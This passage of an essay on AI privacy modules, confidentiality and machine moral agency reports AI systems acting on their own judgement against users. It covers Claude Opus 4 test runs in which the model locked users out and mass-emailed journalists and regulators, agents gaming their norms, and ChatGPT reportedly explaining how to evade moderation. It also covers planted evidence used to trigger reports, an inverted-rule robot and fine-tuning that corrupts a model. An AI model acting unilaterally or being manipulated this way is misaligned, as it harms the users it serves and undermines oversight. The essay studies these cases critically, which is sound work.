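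The models also judged 214 flows from court cases under HIPAA, this time without the gate. GPT-5.4-mini did best, matching the court-based label in 87.8% of cases, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Twenty is a small number and each model had one attempt, but overall accuracy is clearly a poor measure of how a model handles the rare cases in which a privacy module ought to refuse.

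### Whose norm it is

Thornton and colleagues conclude from these results that accountable people should write the privacy policy and that something outside the model should enforce it. The evidence for this is uneven. They acknowledge having only one human annotator, so it is unclear how many of the models' "wrong" role lists another clinician would also have written. The instability between runs does not depend on the human labels, but it would be easier to interpret alongside a measure of how often people disagree with one another, or with themselves a week later.

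Training offers a possible reply, since a model might learn the norms well enough to be trusted with them. *It Takes Two* (2026) starts from a definition of the ideal. Let *A* be the information that a task *T* requires, *D* the information that should stay out, and π the model's probabilities for what it writes. The ideal is

π(· | *A*, *D*, *T*) = π(· | *A*, *T*)

so that the model writes the same thing whether or not it has seen *D*. For the status update, adding the clinic entry to the calendar should leave the message unchanged. The model must also still complete the task, or it could satisfy the equation by always writing nothing.

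To train for this, the model first explains why each item should or should not be disclosed. A copy of the model that has read the reasons for sharing serves as one teacher, and a copy that has read the reasons for withholding serves as another. Training minimises

λ KL(π ‖ π<sub>share</sub>) + (1 − λ) KL(π ‖ π<sub>withhold</sub>)

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance between the two. With both teachers held fixed, this pulls the model towards probabilities proportional to π<sub>share</sub><sup>λ</sup> × π<sub>withhold</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>. Because the two are multiplied, wording becomes likely only if neither teacher considers it very unlikely.

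For example, suppose the sharing teacher assigns probabilities of 0.60 to "at the oncology clinic", 0.30 to "away until two" and 0.10 to no explanation, while the withholding teacher assigns the same options 0.01, 0.50 and 0.49. With λ = 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 11%, 56% and 32%. "Away until two" becomes the most likely option because both teachers give it a substantial probability, even though it ranked second for the sharing teacher.

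Before training, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B withheld everything it should in 32.9% of its answers on held-out tasks. After training, it did so in 82.2%. The share of answers that also included everything required rose from 26.0% to 57.3%, while an earlier method, which rewarded the model for sharing the right items and penalised it for sharing the wrong ones, reached only 26.9%. The gain was smaller on the unfamiliar tasks of PrivacyLens, where the leak rate fell from 41.0% to 32.5%.

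This is real progress, but it doesn't establish who has the authority to decide what may be shared. The training data stated which items the model could disclose, and the model then wrote reasons for those decisions. *It Takes Two* lists the reliance on explicit labels as a limitation, because real norms can be ambiguous. The instructions in AgentCIBench and the steps in PrivacyChecker are likewise judged by whether the model's answer matches a label that somebody else supplied. Much of the evidence also comes from PrivacyLens, whose norms are largely American. It provided cases for Wang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and *It Takes Two*. Training and prompting can therefore make a model much better at following settled norms, but they don't give it the authority to decide unsettled ones.

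Enforcement outside the model is harder to insist on for every task. The Privacy Conductor controls which documents reach the model, but not what the model then writes. It also gives the assistant exactly the requester's permissions. If the manager asks for the employee's calendar, the Privacy Conductor can refuse. But the employee is allowed to read the whole calendar, so an assistant working for the employee receives the clinic entry and can still paste it into the update. A designer could base the check on the message's recipient instead, but then the assistant would lack the entry that explains why Tuesday morning was busy.

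Shared assistants raise both problems together. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested systems that serve several people in one organisation, checking whether each item suited the task and which users could legitimately see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but the models' wrong judgements still limited the results. A sensible design would have a gate make the decisions that depend on roles and documents, and have the model choose the wording, given an explicit statement of what the recipient is entitled to see.

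Somebody still has to write those entitlements. Thornton and colleagues allow this authority to be a person, an organisation or a law. They assume that it can be trusted and treat the quality of its policy as a separate matter, but the dispute in the calendar example is entirely about the quality of the policy. An employer that runs the assistant could write a rule that managers receive the reason for every absence, and the gate would apply it as reliably as the employee's opposite rule.

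The data subject is a better starting point than whoever administers the software. By default, an assistant should share facts about an employee's health only as the employee wishes, and an employer that wants an exception should have to state it openly, where staff can object. But the user and the data subject are often different people. In one AgentCIBench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential matters about three of the user's staff into a status update for a colleague. The to-do list it worked from included a performance warning, a credit counselling call and the results of a prenatal screening. The user's approval would not have made that message acceptable. An assistant that asks its user before sending therefore also needs to check whether the user is the right person to ask. In some situations, such as a risk of serious harm, even the data subject's refusal may not be final.

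## When confidentiality conflicts with a duty to tell someone

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he planned to kill a woman when she returned from a summer abroad. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

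In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist's confidentiality has a limit. A therapist must use reasonable care to protect a person if the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. This could mean warning the person, calling the police or taking some other step. The court added that the therapist should disclose discreetly and preserve as much of the patient's privacy as preventing the danger allows.

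The court left most of the hard decisions to the therapist. It set no probability at which a danger becomes serious, and it did not rank the steps a therapist could take. Psychiatrists had argued that they could not reliably predict violence, and the majority answered that it expected reasonable skill, not perfect prediction. Californian courts soon limited the duty. In 1978 an appeal court declined to extend it to patients who threaten only themselves, and in 1980 the state's Supreme Court declined to extend it to threats with no identifiable target.

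One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, predicted that the duty would lead to more violence because patients would avoid treatment or hide what mattered most. In a 2014 comparison of US states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had raised homicides by about 5%. His comparison can't establish that the laws made patients stay silent. Still, a duty to disclose is not obviously the safer rule, even if the only goal is to save lives.

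### A smart home and a teenager's marijuana

A module needs such judgements stated explicitly, or a procedure for reaching them. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) demonstrate one procedure on a much less serious secret. A house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possession is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the adults, or alert both the adults and the police.

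Three stakeholders supply norms in advance:

- **The family.** Smoking marijuana counts as bad behaviour. If a child behaves badly, the house should alert the parents. Once the parents know, it should not alert the police. The teenager adds that smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
- **The manufacturer.** The company should do good to its customers and obey the law. Doing good to customers means not reporting them to the police unless the law requires it.
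- **The law.** A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should hear of illegal behaviour.

Each norm promotes one or more values, such as privacy or legality. The house builds five arguments from these norms and its own observations.

| Argument | Source | Conclusion | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Alert the parents and not the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
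| B | Law | Alert the police | Health, legality | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not alert the police | Customers' good, privacy | B |
| D | Teenager | Medical smoking is not illegal | None | B |
| E | The house's observation | The smoking is recreational | None | D |

The conclusions of A and C contradict B. D instead attacks B's inference from smoking to illegality, and E attacks the assumption D depends on.

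Formal argumentation is a branch of logic that uses such attacks to determine which arguments can be accepted together. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member attacks another and every outside argument that attacks a member is itself attacked by a member. Nothing attacks E, so E belongs to every largest acceptable set and D belongs to none. The two largest acceptable sets are {B, E}, which supports calling the police, and {A, C, E}, which does not.

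To choose between them, Liao and colleagues rank the values in the order legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health. They then compare groups of values using what they call the democratic principle, under which one group is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains one that ranks at least as high. With a complete ranking, this amounts to comparing the highest value in each group. {B, E} contains legality, which outranks everything in the other set, so the house alerts the police.

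Moving responsibility above legality reverses the result. Under the alternative, elitist principle, groups are compared by their lowest values. The first row below is the published example, and the others follow from the same definitions.

| Ranking, highest first | Highest values compared | Lowest values compared |
|---|---|---|
| Legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health | Police | Tie |
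| Responsibility, legality, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health | No police | Tie |
| Health, legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good | Tie | Police |
| Responsibility, privacy, autonomy, customers' good, health, legality | No police | No police |

In the first row, legality overrides four values that the police option lacks. In the third row, the two sides tie on the highest value because both claim to protect the teenager's health. A family could probably say whether it cares more about responsibility or legality, but few would have a view on whether to compare the highest values or the lowest. That choice can also decide whether police come to the home.

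Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given. They expect certification authorities to supply one when approving a product, and suggest that users could set their own where little is at stake. They also note that the process could be unfair, because a stakeholder who submits norms last, after reading everyone else's, could write them to prevail over the others.

The ranking matters only because the house has concluded that the smoking was not medical (argument E). Without E, nothing attacks D, and D eliminates B. The only largest acceptable set is then {A, C, D}, and the house does not call the police under any ranking in the table. A camera may record a teenager smoking, but it is hard to see how it would establish that the smoking was not medical. The designers' reading of the law matters just as much. Many legal systems do not oblige private people to report minor offences. If the law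 allows a report but does not require one, argument B no longer establishes a duty to call the police, and there is no dilemma.

### Three steps for settling a dispute

The 2023 journal version of *The Jiminy Advisor* replaces the ranking of values with the three-step procedure outlined earlier: compare the stakeholders' arguments, pool their norms, and rank the stakeholders only if the dispute remains. Its example is a smart speaker in Norway that records users and picks up signs of an event that could kill many people.

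The users' norms require the speaker to protect their privacy and to report grave dangers to society. The manufacturer's norm is to collect data without permission when a danger appears. The legal norms require the speaker to comply with the law, and require businesses in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. In this example, the designers specified that protecting users' privacy conflicts both with reporting the danger and with complying with the law.

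| Stage | Duties that can stand together |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | Law: comply with the law. Manufacturer: collect data. Users: protect privacy |
| Step 1: arguments compared | Collect data and report, *or* protect privacy |
| Step 2: norms pooled | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report, *or* collect data and report, *or* comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Step 3: stakeholders ranked | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report |

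Pooling the norms makes the conflict worse here. The manufacturer's norm counts registration in Norway as doing business there, and the legal norm requires businesses there to follow the GDPR. Together they create a duty that neither creates alone, and the number of options grows from two to three. In a variant where the legal norm about the GDPR is replaced by a permission not to protect users' privacy, pooling settles the dispute without any ranking of stakeholders, and the speaker reports.

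In the original version, the rules in the third step depend on the situation. If the speaker collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. If it finds a threat, the law takes priority over the users, and otherwise the users take priority over the law. This improves on a single fixed ranking because it lets privacy come first when there is no threat.

The speaker's final duty to report comes from the users' own norms. Considered alone, the users rank privacy above their norm about reporting, so that norm has no effect. When the law overrides their demand for privacy, the reporting norm takes effect again, to their disadvantage. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, acknowledge the general weakness that stakeholders cannot control how the adviser uses their norms. They propose a version in which the stakeholders' software avatars argue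 with one another and choose their own tactics. Studies with real users were still at the planning stage.

The procedure may also end with several options or none. In that case, *The Jiminy Advisor* suggests either leaving the agent's actions unconstrained or passing on the duties from a group of options that do not conflict. Neither approach is reassuring if someone's life is at stake. Jiminy's designers also ask who would buy a "surveillance" device that reported every breach of the law, so they do not regard reporting as the default.

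*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* adds that Jiminy often struggles in large environments where the consequences of an action are unclear. The thesis uses Jiminy-style advisers to supervise agents that learn by trial and error, and tests them in simulated taxi environments. It also identifies norm avoidance, in which an agent games its norms instead of following them. An assistant that hears confidences might similarly learn to change the subject before a user says anything it would have to report.

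### GRACE's therapy assistant

A therapy assistant has less time to consult stakeholders. Jahn and colleagues use a hypothetical one to explain how the moral module, core model and guard in GRACE work together. The moral module starts with two default rules of the kind Horty describes:

- δ1: *D*(*X*) → protect *X* (if *X* is private data, protect it)
- δ2: *W*(*X*) → follow *X* (if the patient expresses a wish *X*, follow it)

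The second rule is stronger, so δ1 < δ2. This lets a patient consent to share something that the assistant would otherwise keep private.

A depressed patient then writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The moral module classifies the patient's location as private and finds no explicit wish, so only δ1 applies and the only permitted kind of action is protecting the location. The core model can't send help without revealing where the patient is, so it does nothing. The guard confirms that this discloses nothing and approves it. The patient gets no help even though all three parts worked as designed.

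A moral adviser, who could be a human overseer or an expert committee, now reviews what happened. The adviser's feedback has three parts: the action that was wrong (doing nothing), the kind of action expected instead (reporting the risk), and the reason (the harm was foreseeable). The moral module then works out where the fault lay. Reporting was not among the actions it had permitted, so its own rules were at fault, not the core model or the guard. It therefore adds a third rule:

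- δ3: *F*(*X*) → report *X* (if harm *X* is foreseeable, report it)

It ranks δ3 above every rule that applied in the criticised case, here only δ1. The correction works much like a precedent with a recorded reason, because it ranks foreseeable harm only against the considerations present in that case.

In the next message, the patient announces the same plan and adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply, and the correction only partly resolves the conflict. δ3 defeats δ1, so privacy no longer prevents a report. But the earlier case involved no wish, so the module has no ranking between δ2 and δ3. It permits either reporting the risk or following the patient's wish, and leaves the choice to the core model.

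Jahn and colleagues defend this by arguing that the core model can estimate how likely the patient is to go through with the plan and whether intervention would work. It probably has the best information in the system. But they designed GRACE to keep moral limits from depending on an opaque policy that also pursues a task, and here that policy decides whether anyone tries to save the patient. The guard doesn't protect the patient either, because it can reject a call to the wrong number but would approve respecting the patient's wish.

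The adviser could rank δ3 above δ2 after reviewing this second case. The remaining difficulty would be *F*, because someone or something has to decide whether harm is foreseeable when a patient writes "this job is killing me", and a language model will usually do it. The word "foreseeable" leaves as much to judgement as "serious danger" does in the Tarasoff ruling. Relying on corrections also means that the adviser first learns from this kind of case after the patient has gone to the park. A designer should therefore test the adviser on many invented messages before any patient uses the system.

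GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents that learn by trial and error and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full open-source version. They have not yet measured how reliably such agents keep to their norms or tested whether the system can learn from real human advisers. The therapy conversations are worked examples, not trial results, and Jahn and colleagues say they do not endorse the hasty use of AI in psychotherapy.

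### Reports that nobody requested

A core model may also report people without a rule telling it to. In May 2025, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4. When testers gave the model access to a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently locked users out of systems or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, its instructions urged it to act boldly on its values and follow its conscience. Working for a fictional drug company, it found evidence of falsified trial data and tried to alert US regulators.

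In November 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues tested several model families on staged misconduct and found that their rates of reporting it to outsiders varied widely. Prompts that encouraged agents to act morally raised the rate substantially. Making the task more complex lowered it, and so did adding tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agents obvious things to do other than report.

These influences are unrelated to how serious the misconduct is, so an agent swayed by them is not a reliable judge of when to break a confidence. The tests also used planted evidence, and a malicious outsider could plant evidence too, for example by leaving a forged document in a shared folder so that an assistant reports its own user. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information.

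OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec listed whistleblowing among the goals a model must not adopt on its own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct could be right in principle once other options have run out. But it asks Claude to essentially rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the model's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue.

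That is a sensible restriction on the model. It also means that a warning reaches the outside world only if the provider sends it.

### What OpenAI did about a threat of violence

In August 2025, OpenAI said that when its systems detect a user who is planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may inform the police. At that time it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so the policy would not have covered the patient in GRACE's example.

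In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a Canadian user's account, and human reviewers examined it. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, a decision it is now defending in court. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not contacted the police because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the victims were the shooter's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant, and five pupils aged 12 and 13.

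*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, describes roughly a dozen employees who looked at the account, some of whom wanted to call the police. Leadership decided against it. The page also includes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary explains in the letter that a user may be dangerous without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company would refer the same account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, because the shooter had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

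The lawsuits concern whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven in April 2026 and survivors filed 30 more in September. British Columbia sued later that month and alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended calling the police. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the claims, denying that it has the special duty a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It has also denied a duty to warn in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

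The comparison with Tarasoff can support arguments on both sides. The therapist's duty arose from a professional relationship with one patient, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom it has never assessed. If the conversations identified no victim, even a Californian therapist might have had no duty to warn. But the Tarasoff court was concerned with what the therapist knew or should have known, and OpenAI's own staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police. Even if a court found no legal duty, the moral question would remain, as OpenAI in effect accepts by saying that it would now report the account.

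OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The same article cites an earlier press report that ChatGPT had explained how to evade OpenAI's moderation and make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. Even if OpenAI's figures are complete, a refusal only withholds an answer from the user and does not alert anyone else to the danger. A pattern of 1,800 refusals can also be a warning sign even when no single refusal is.

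The dispute over confidentiality continued after the shooter's death. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI later asked the court to keep the conversations in the lawsuits sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed publication with limited redactions and noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province's agencies had asked for secrecy.

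### Disclosure, silence and referral to a person

The argument for disclosure is strongest when the assistant knows about a danger and the person at risk does not. Tarasoff could have stayed with friends or asked for protection if anyone had warned her. A person who is killed cannot object later, and the speaker's interest in secrecy counts for little against a life.

Disclosure leads to false alarms, and their number grows with the number of users. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 million users will carry out an attack, and that a detector finds nine of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. Even a detector this accurate would flag about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 would concern a real attacker. Some of the harmless people would be novelists or angry teenagers who needed to talk. If the assistant automatically reported every alert, the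 police would soon have to ignore its reports.

Silence avoids all of these errors and may keep dangerous people talking to an assistant that urges them to get help. It is also easy to apply consistently, because the assistant does not need to predict anything. It may well be the best policy for the teenager's marijuana, at least towards the police. Its errors are rare but can be irreversible. They are also more noticeable than its successes, because a family can sue over a warning that never came, while nobody hears about the thousands of conversations a company rightly kept private. Public pressure after a tragedy will therefore tend to push providers towards reporting too much.

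Referring cases to a human reviewer reduces both kinds of error if the reviewer is good at the job. Suppose reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms in the example above and keep eight of the nine true ones. The police then receive about 108 reports, and roughly one in 13 concerns a real attacker. Many people would accept around 100 mistaken visits to stop eight attacks, although the people visited by mistake probably would not. The numbers are invented, but they show why the quality of the review matters more than having one.

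In the Tumbler Ridge case, for example, OpenAI did refer the matter to people, but the threshold they applied led them not to report it. A reviewer can also be too slow when a patient is already on the way to the park. The reviewer may have an interest in the outcome, as a company's managers do when a report would bring bad publicity. Asking the user works well for the clinic appointment but is useless when the user is the source of the danger. Referral is also itself a disclosure, because a stranger reads a private conversation. In terms of contextual integrity, it adds a recipient the user may not have expected.

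If the harm is minor or already past, an assistant should keep the confidence or raise the matter with the user. If a threat to others is serious but the evidence is uncertain, trained reviewers should decide whether to tell someone under a written threshold, preferably with some independence from the managers who bear the commercial cost. The core model should not choose to contact the police by itself, because irrelevant features of a prompt easily change its decisions.

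People should decide in advance how the system will respond to an immediate threat to life. When GRACE leaves the conflict between the patient's wish and the risk of harm unranked, that would be a reasonable signal to call a clinician, but the system also needs a fixed action in case no clinician replies within a minute or two. For a therapy service, the better fixed action is to tell emergency services the location and nature of the risk and share nothing else from the conversation. The service should explain this to patients before they confide anything, as human therapists commonly explain the limits of confidentiality at a first session. A patient who then asks the assistant not to intervene is asking it to depart from terms they accepted when calmer, so the request carries less weight than the general rule about following wishes would suggest.

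## The difference between being constrained and being a moral agent

A therapy assistant that calls emergency services under a fixed rule does what a conscientious clinician would do. Most people would call the clinician a moral agent but hesitate to call the assistant one. Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to be answerable for doing so, and philosophers disagree about whether any machine could have it. The answer affects how far anyone should trust an assistant in situations its designers never considered, and who takes the blame when it does harm.

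### Degrees of machine morality

The philosopher James Moor drew the best-known distinctions between kinds of ethical agent in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built it that way. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum although nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and uses them to decide what to do, as GenEth does when it compares two actions duty by duty. A full ethical agent makes moral judgements in all areas of life and can usually justify them. Moor's example is an ordinary adult, whom people normally credit with consciousness, intentions and free will.

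In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen place machines on two scales: how independently they act, and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts. A gun with a childproof catch is low on both. It has what they call operational morality, because its designers foresaw a danger and built in a safeguard, so the gun itself makes no decisions. A machine has functional morality if it can itself assess some moral features of a situation and respond to them. An autopilot has great independence but little moral sensitivity, while the reverse is true of a program that advises doctors on ethics. Full moral agency requires a high degree of both.

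In the calendar example, an email template that leaves no room for a reason gives the assistant operational morality. PrivacyChecker gives it a degree of functional morality, because the model has to judge each flow of information. A language model is hard to place in Moor's scheme. It resembles an implicit agent because it contains no readable list of norms, but it can also write a competent moral argument, as an explicit agent should.

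### The argument for constraint without agency

Many people who work with these modules would accept some version of this argument:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A moral agent can revise those reasons.
3. A moral agent can answer for what it does.
4. A module only limits which of the core model's actions get through.
5. So a module gives an assistant constraint without moral agency.

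The argument that these modules are not moral agents rests on three separate requirements for moral agency: acting for reasons, revising those reasons and answering for one's conduct. Its defenders need to show only that modules fail to meet one of these, while a critic has to show that a module meets all three or that the one it fails to meet is unnecessary.

Kant's example of doing the right thing for a non-moral reason is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper would stop if cheating became profitable and safe. A guard that blocks an email because it names a clinic seems even further from acting for a moral reason, since it only detects that the text matches a rule.

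But a constrained agent can still act for good reasons. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt imagined a man, Black, who can control the decisions of another man, Jones. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the act although he could not have avoided it. A guard is in Black's position. If the core model leaves out the clinic and the guard has nothing to block, any moral agency must lie in why the model left it out. Operators can also learn more about the core model's tendencies from how often the guard intervenes than from how rarely a bad email gets through.

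In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the demand for reasons and defend what they call "mindless morality". They count something as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not it has intentions or feelings. By this standard, the shields of Anand and colleagues don't qualify because they can't change their own rules, but an assistant that learns from its users might well qualify.

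Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that AI systems resemble the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which act like people but experience nothing. She argues that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot understand what it means to hurt someone. It also has no desires of its own to govern, so it is neither autonomous nor accountable. Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. She counts them as part of the moral world because their designers and users give them purposes and they have real effects, but she holds that they lack intentions to act that arise from freedom.

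Functionalists answer that a mental state is defined by what it does. On this view, an assistant has the employee's privacy as a reason if that consideration regularly changes what it writes, combines sensibly with other considerations, and loses its force when the employee consents. Functionalists require nothing further about its inner life. Jahn and colleagues avoid the dispute by treating an assistant as if it had reasons.

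Functionalism makes the question testable, but current models do not pass the test easily. In the refund audit, neighbouring cases shifted the verdicts of even the strongest models. People are inconsistent too, so these shifts don't prove that the models have no reasons.

Both sides could be right about different things. The functionalist's test is about how an assistant responds to privacy, which is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to let it write to a manager. Véliz's objection is much harder to dismiss when someone is deciding whether to resent the assistant for a betrayal, because that depends on whether there is anyone to resent.

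A person's reasons can also be better than the rules they profess. Nomy Arpaly discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, but helps him anyway because he has come to know Jim as a person. Arpaly thinks Huck acts for the right reasons while believing he is doing wrong, whereas a guard module that enforced Huck's stated principles would have sent Jim back.

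Most rule-based modules cannot revise their reasons, but a few can change. GRACE adds rules after criticism from an adviser, and the chatbot monitor of Dyoub and colleagues learns from an expert's labels. A defender of the argument would say that the adviser or expert did the revising and the module only recorded the result. Children also revise their views because adults tell them to, but they later learn to criticise one commitment in the light of another. GenEth does something slightly similar when it reports that two verdicts conflict, although an ethicist has to decide which one to give up.

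Language models are better at criticizing rules than at retaining their criticisms. An assistant might explain on Monday why a company's absence policy is unfair to people with chronic illnesses, then apply the policy without objection on Tuesday, because it keeps nothing from Monday's conversation unless the software saved it. Designers may be content with this, because although an assistant that could permanently rewrite its own norms would be closer to a moral agent, the people who approved it could not rely on its original limits staying in place.

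Answering for an action can mean explaining it or accepting blame or punishment for it. Some modules explain their verdicts well. GenEth, for example, can trace a verdict to a clause and the clause to its cases. But Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can punish a machine, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Floridi and Sanders would say that an artificial agent can be accountable, as the source of a good or bad action, without being responsible in the sense that makes blame or praise appropriate. People can still respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Functionalists might add that the law holds companies liable even though they also lack feelings. But a company has money to pay damages and directors who don't want to lose their jobs. An assistant has neither, so the comparison mostly shows why someone seeking damages would sue its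 provider.

A guard only limits what gets through, but some modules also choose what to do. The Andersons' eldercare robot uses its learned principle to choose from a scored list of actions, and it leaves its charger to look for residents who need help. People still supplied the duties and the judged cases.

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that adding a module does not create a moral agent. It leaves open whether the core model and the module together are one, just as a person can be a moral agent although no single part of the brain is. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins instead ask why anyone should want machines to be moral agents. They argue that much of what people call moral behaviour in machines is simply safety, and that a machine does not need moral capacities just because it works in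 a setting where moral questions arise.

### When somebody inverts the rules

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how little it takes to make a helpful robot harmful. They used two Nao robots. One stood in for a human playing a game in which moving onto the correct one of two floor buttons earned a reward and moving onto the other brought a penalty. The second robot was an assistant that had information on which button was correct.

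About once a second, the assistant's "ethical layer" considered five actions: doing nothing, going to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button. It predicted where both players would end up after each action, on the assumption that the human would follow any advice. It then scored each player's predicted position by

*q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(*d* − 0.25)</sup>)

where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and a player more than a metre away from it scores almost 1. The layer imposed the action with the highest value if the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

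Everything then depended on one line of code, which determined whose score counted.

| What the robot maximises | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|
| The human's score | Points out the right button | Does not interfere |
| Its own score | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| The human's score with a minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the wrong button |

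With the minus sign, letting the human reach the right button scores about −1 and misdirecting them scores about −0.08, so the robot misdirects them. It uses the same predictions that made it helpful. The game was very simple and the human was another robot, but the point does not depend on realism. An assistant that can work out which facts would embarrass an employee could use that ability to protect the employee or to embarrass them.

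If somebody changed "withhold" to "include" in a module's rule "withhold health information from the employer", the module would enforce the new rule just as reliably, and a proof that it always follows its rules would still be valid. A decent human assistant who received the edited rule would question it. This is probably the clearest difference between constraint and agency, because a moral agent has some understanding of what the rule is for, and editing the rule doesn't remove that understanding.

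A language model might flag the edited rule as questionable too, since it has learned much about how people treat medical information. That protects against a tampered policy file, but not against tampering with the model itself. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on several thousand examples of insecure computer code, and the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. People can also be corrupted, but rarely with so little effort, and unlike a person, a corrupted model can be run in a million copies at once.

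Vanderelst and Winfield considered having robots verify their rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent such misuse and that regulation backed by law is needed.

### When breaking the rule would be right

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He instead correctly reported a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

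An assistant can face a much smaller version of this. Suppose its rule on health information has an exception for ambulance crews. An employee falls ill on a company boat, and a colleague who is speaking to the coastguard asks the assistant what medicines the employee takes. A guard that applies the text literally blocks the answer, though anyone who understands why the exception exists would give it.

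An assistant that followed the exception for ambulance crews would be obeying a longer rule, which default logic handles well. The coastguard case, however, requires the assistant to act on a reason that is not in any rule. Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil argued in 2017 that software agents need to represent the values behind their norms, so that they can recognise when violating a norm serves those values better than complying. Such an agent would handle the coastguard case, provided that somebody had recorded "saving life" as a value and ranked it above privacy.

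The trouble is that an assistant willing to break rules for good reasons can also be tricked into breaking them. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of breaking it for nothing. On a simple calculation, the assistant should break the rule when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

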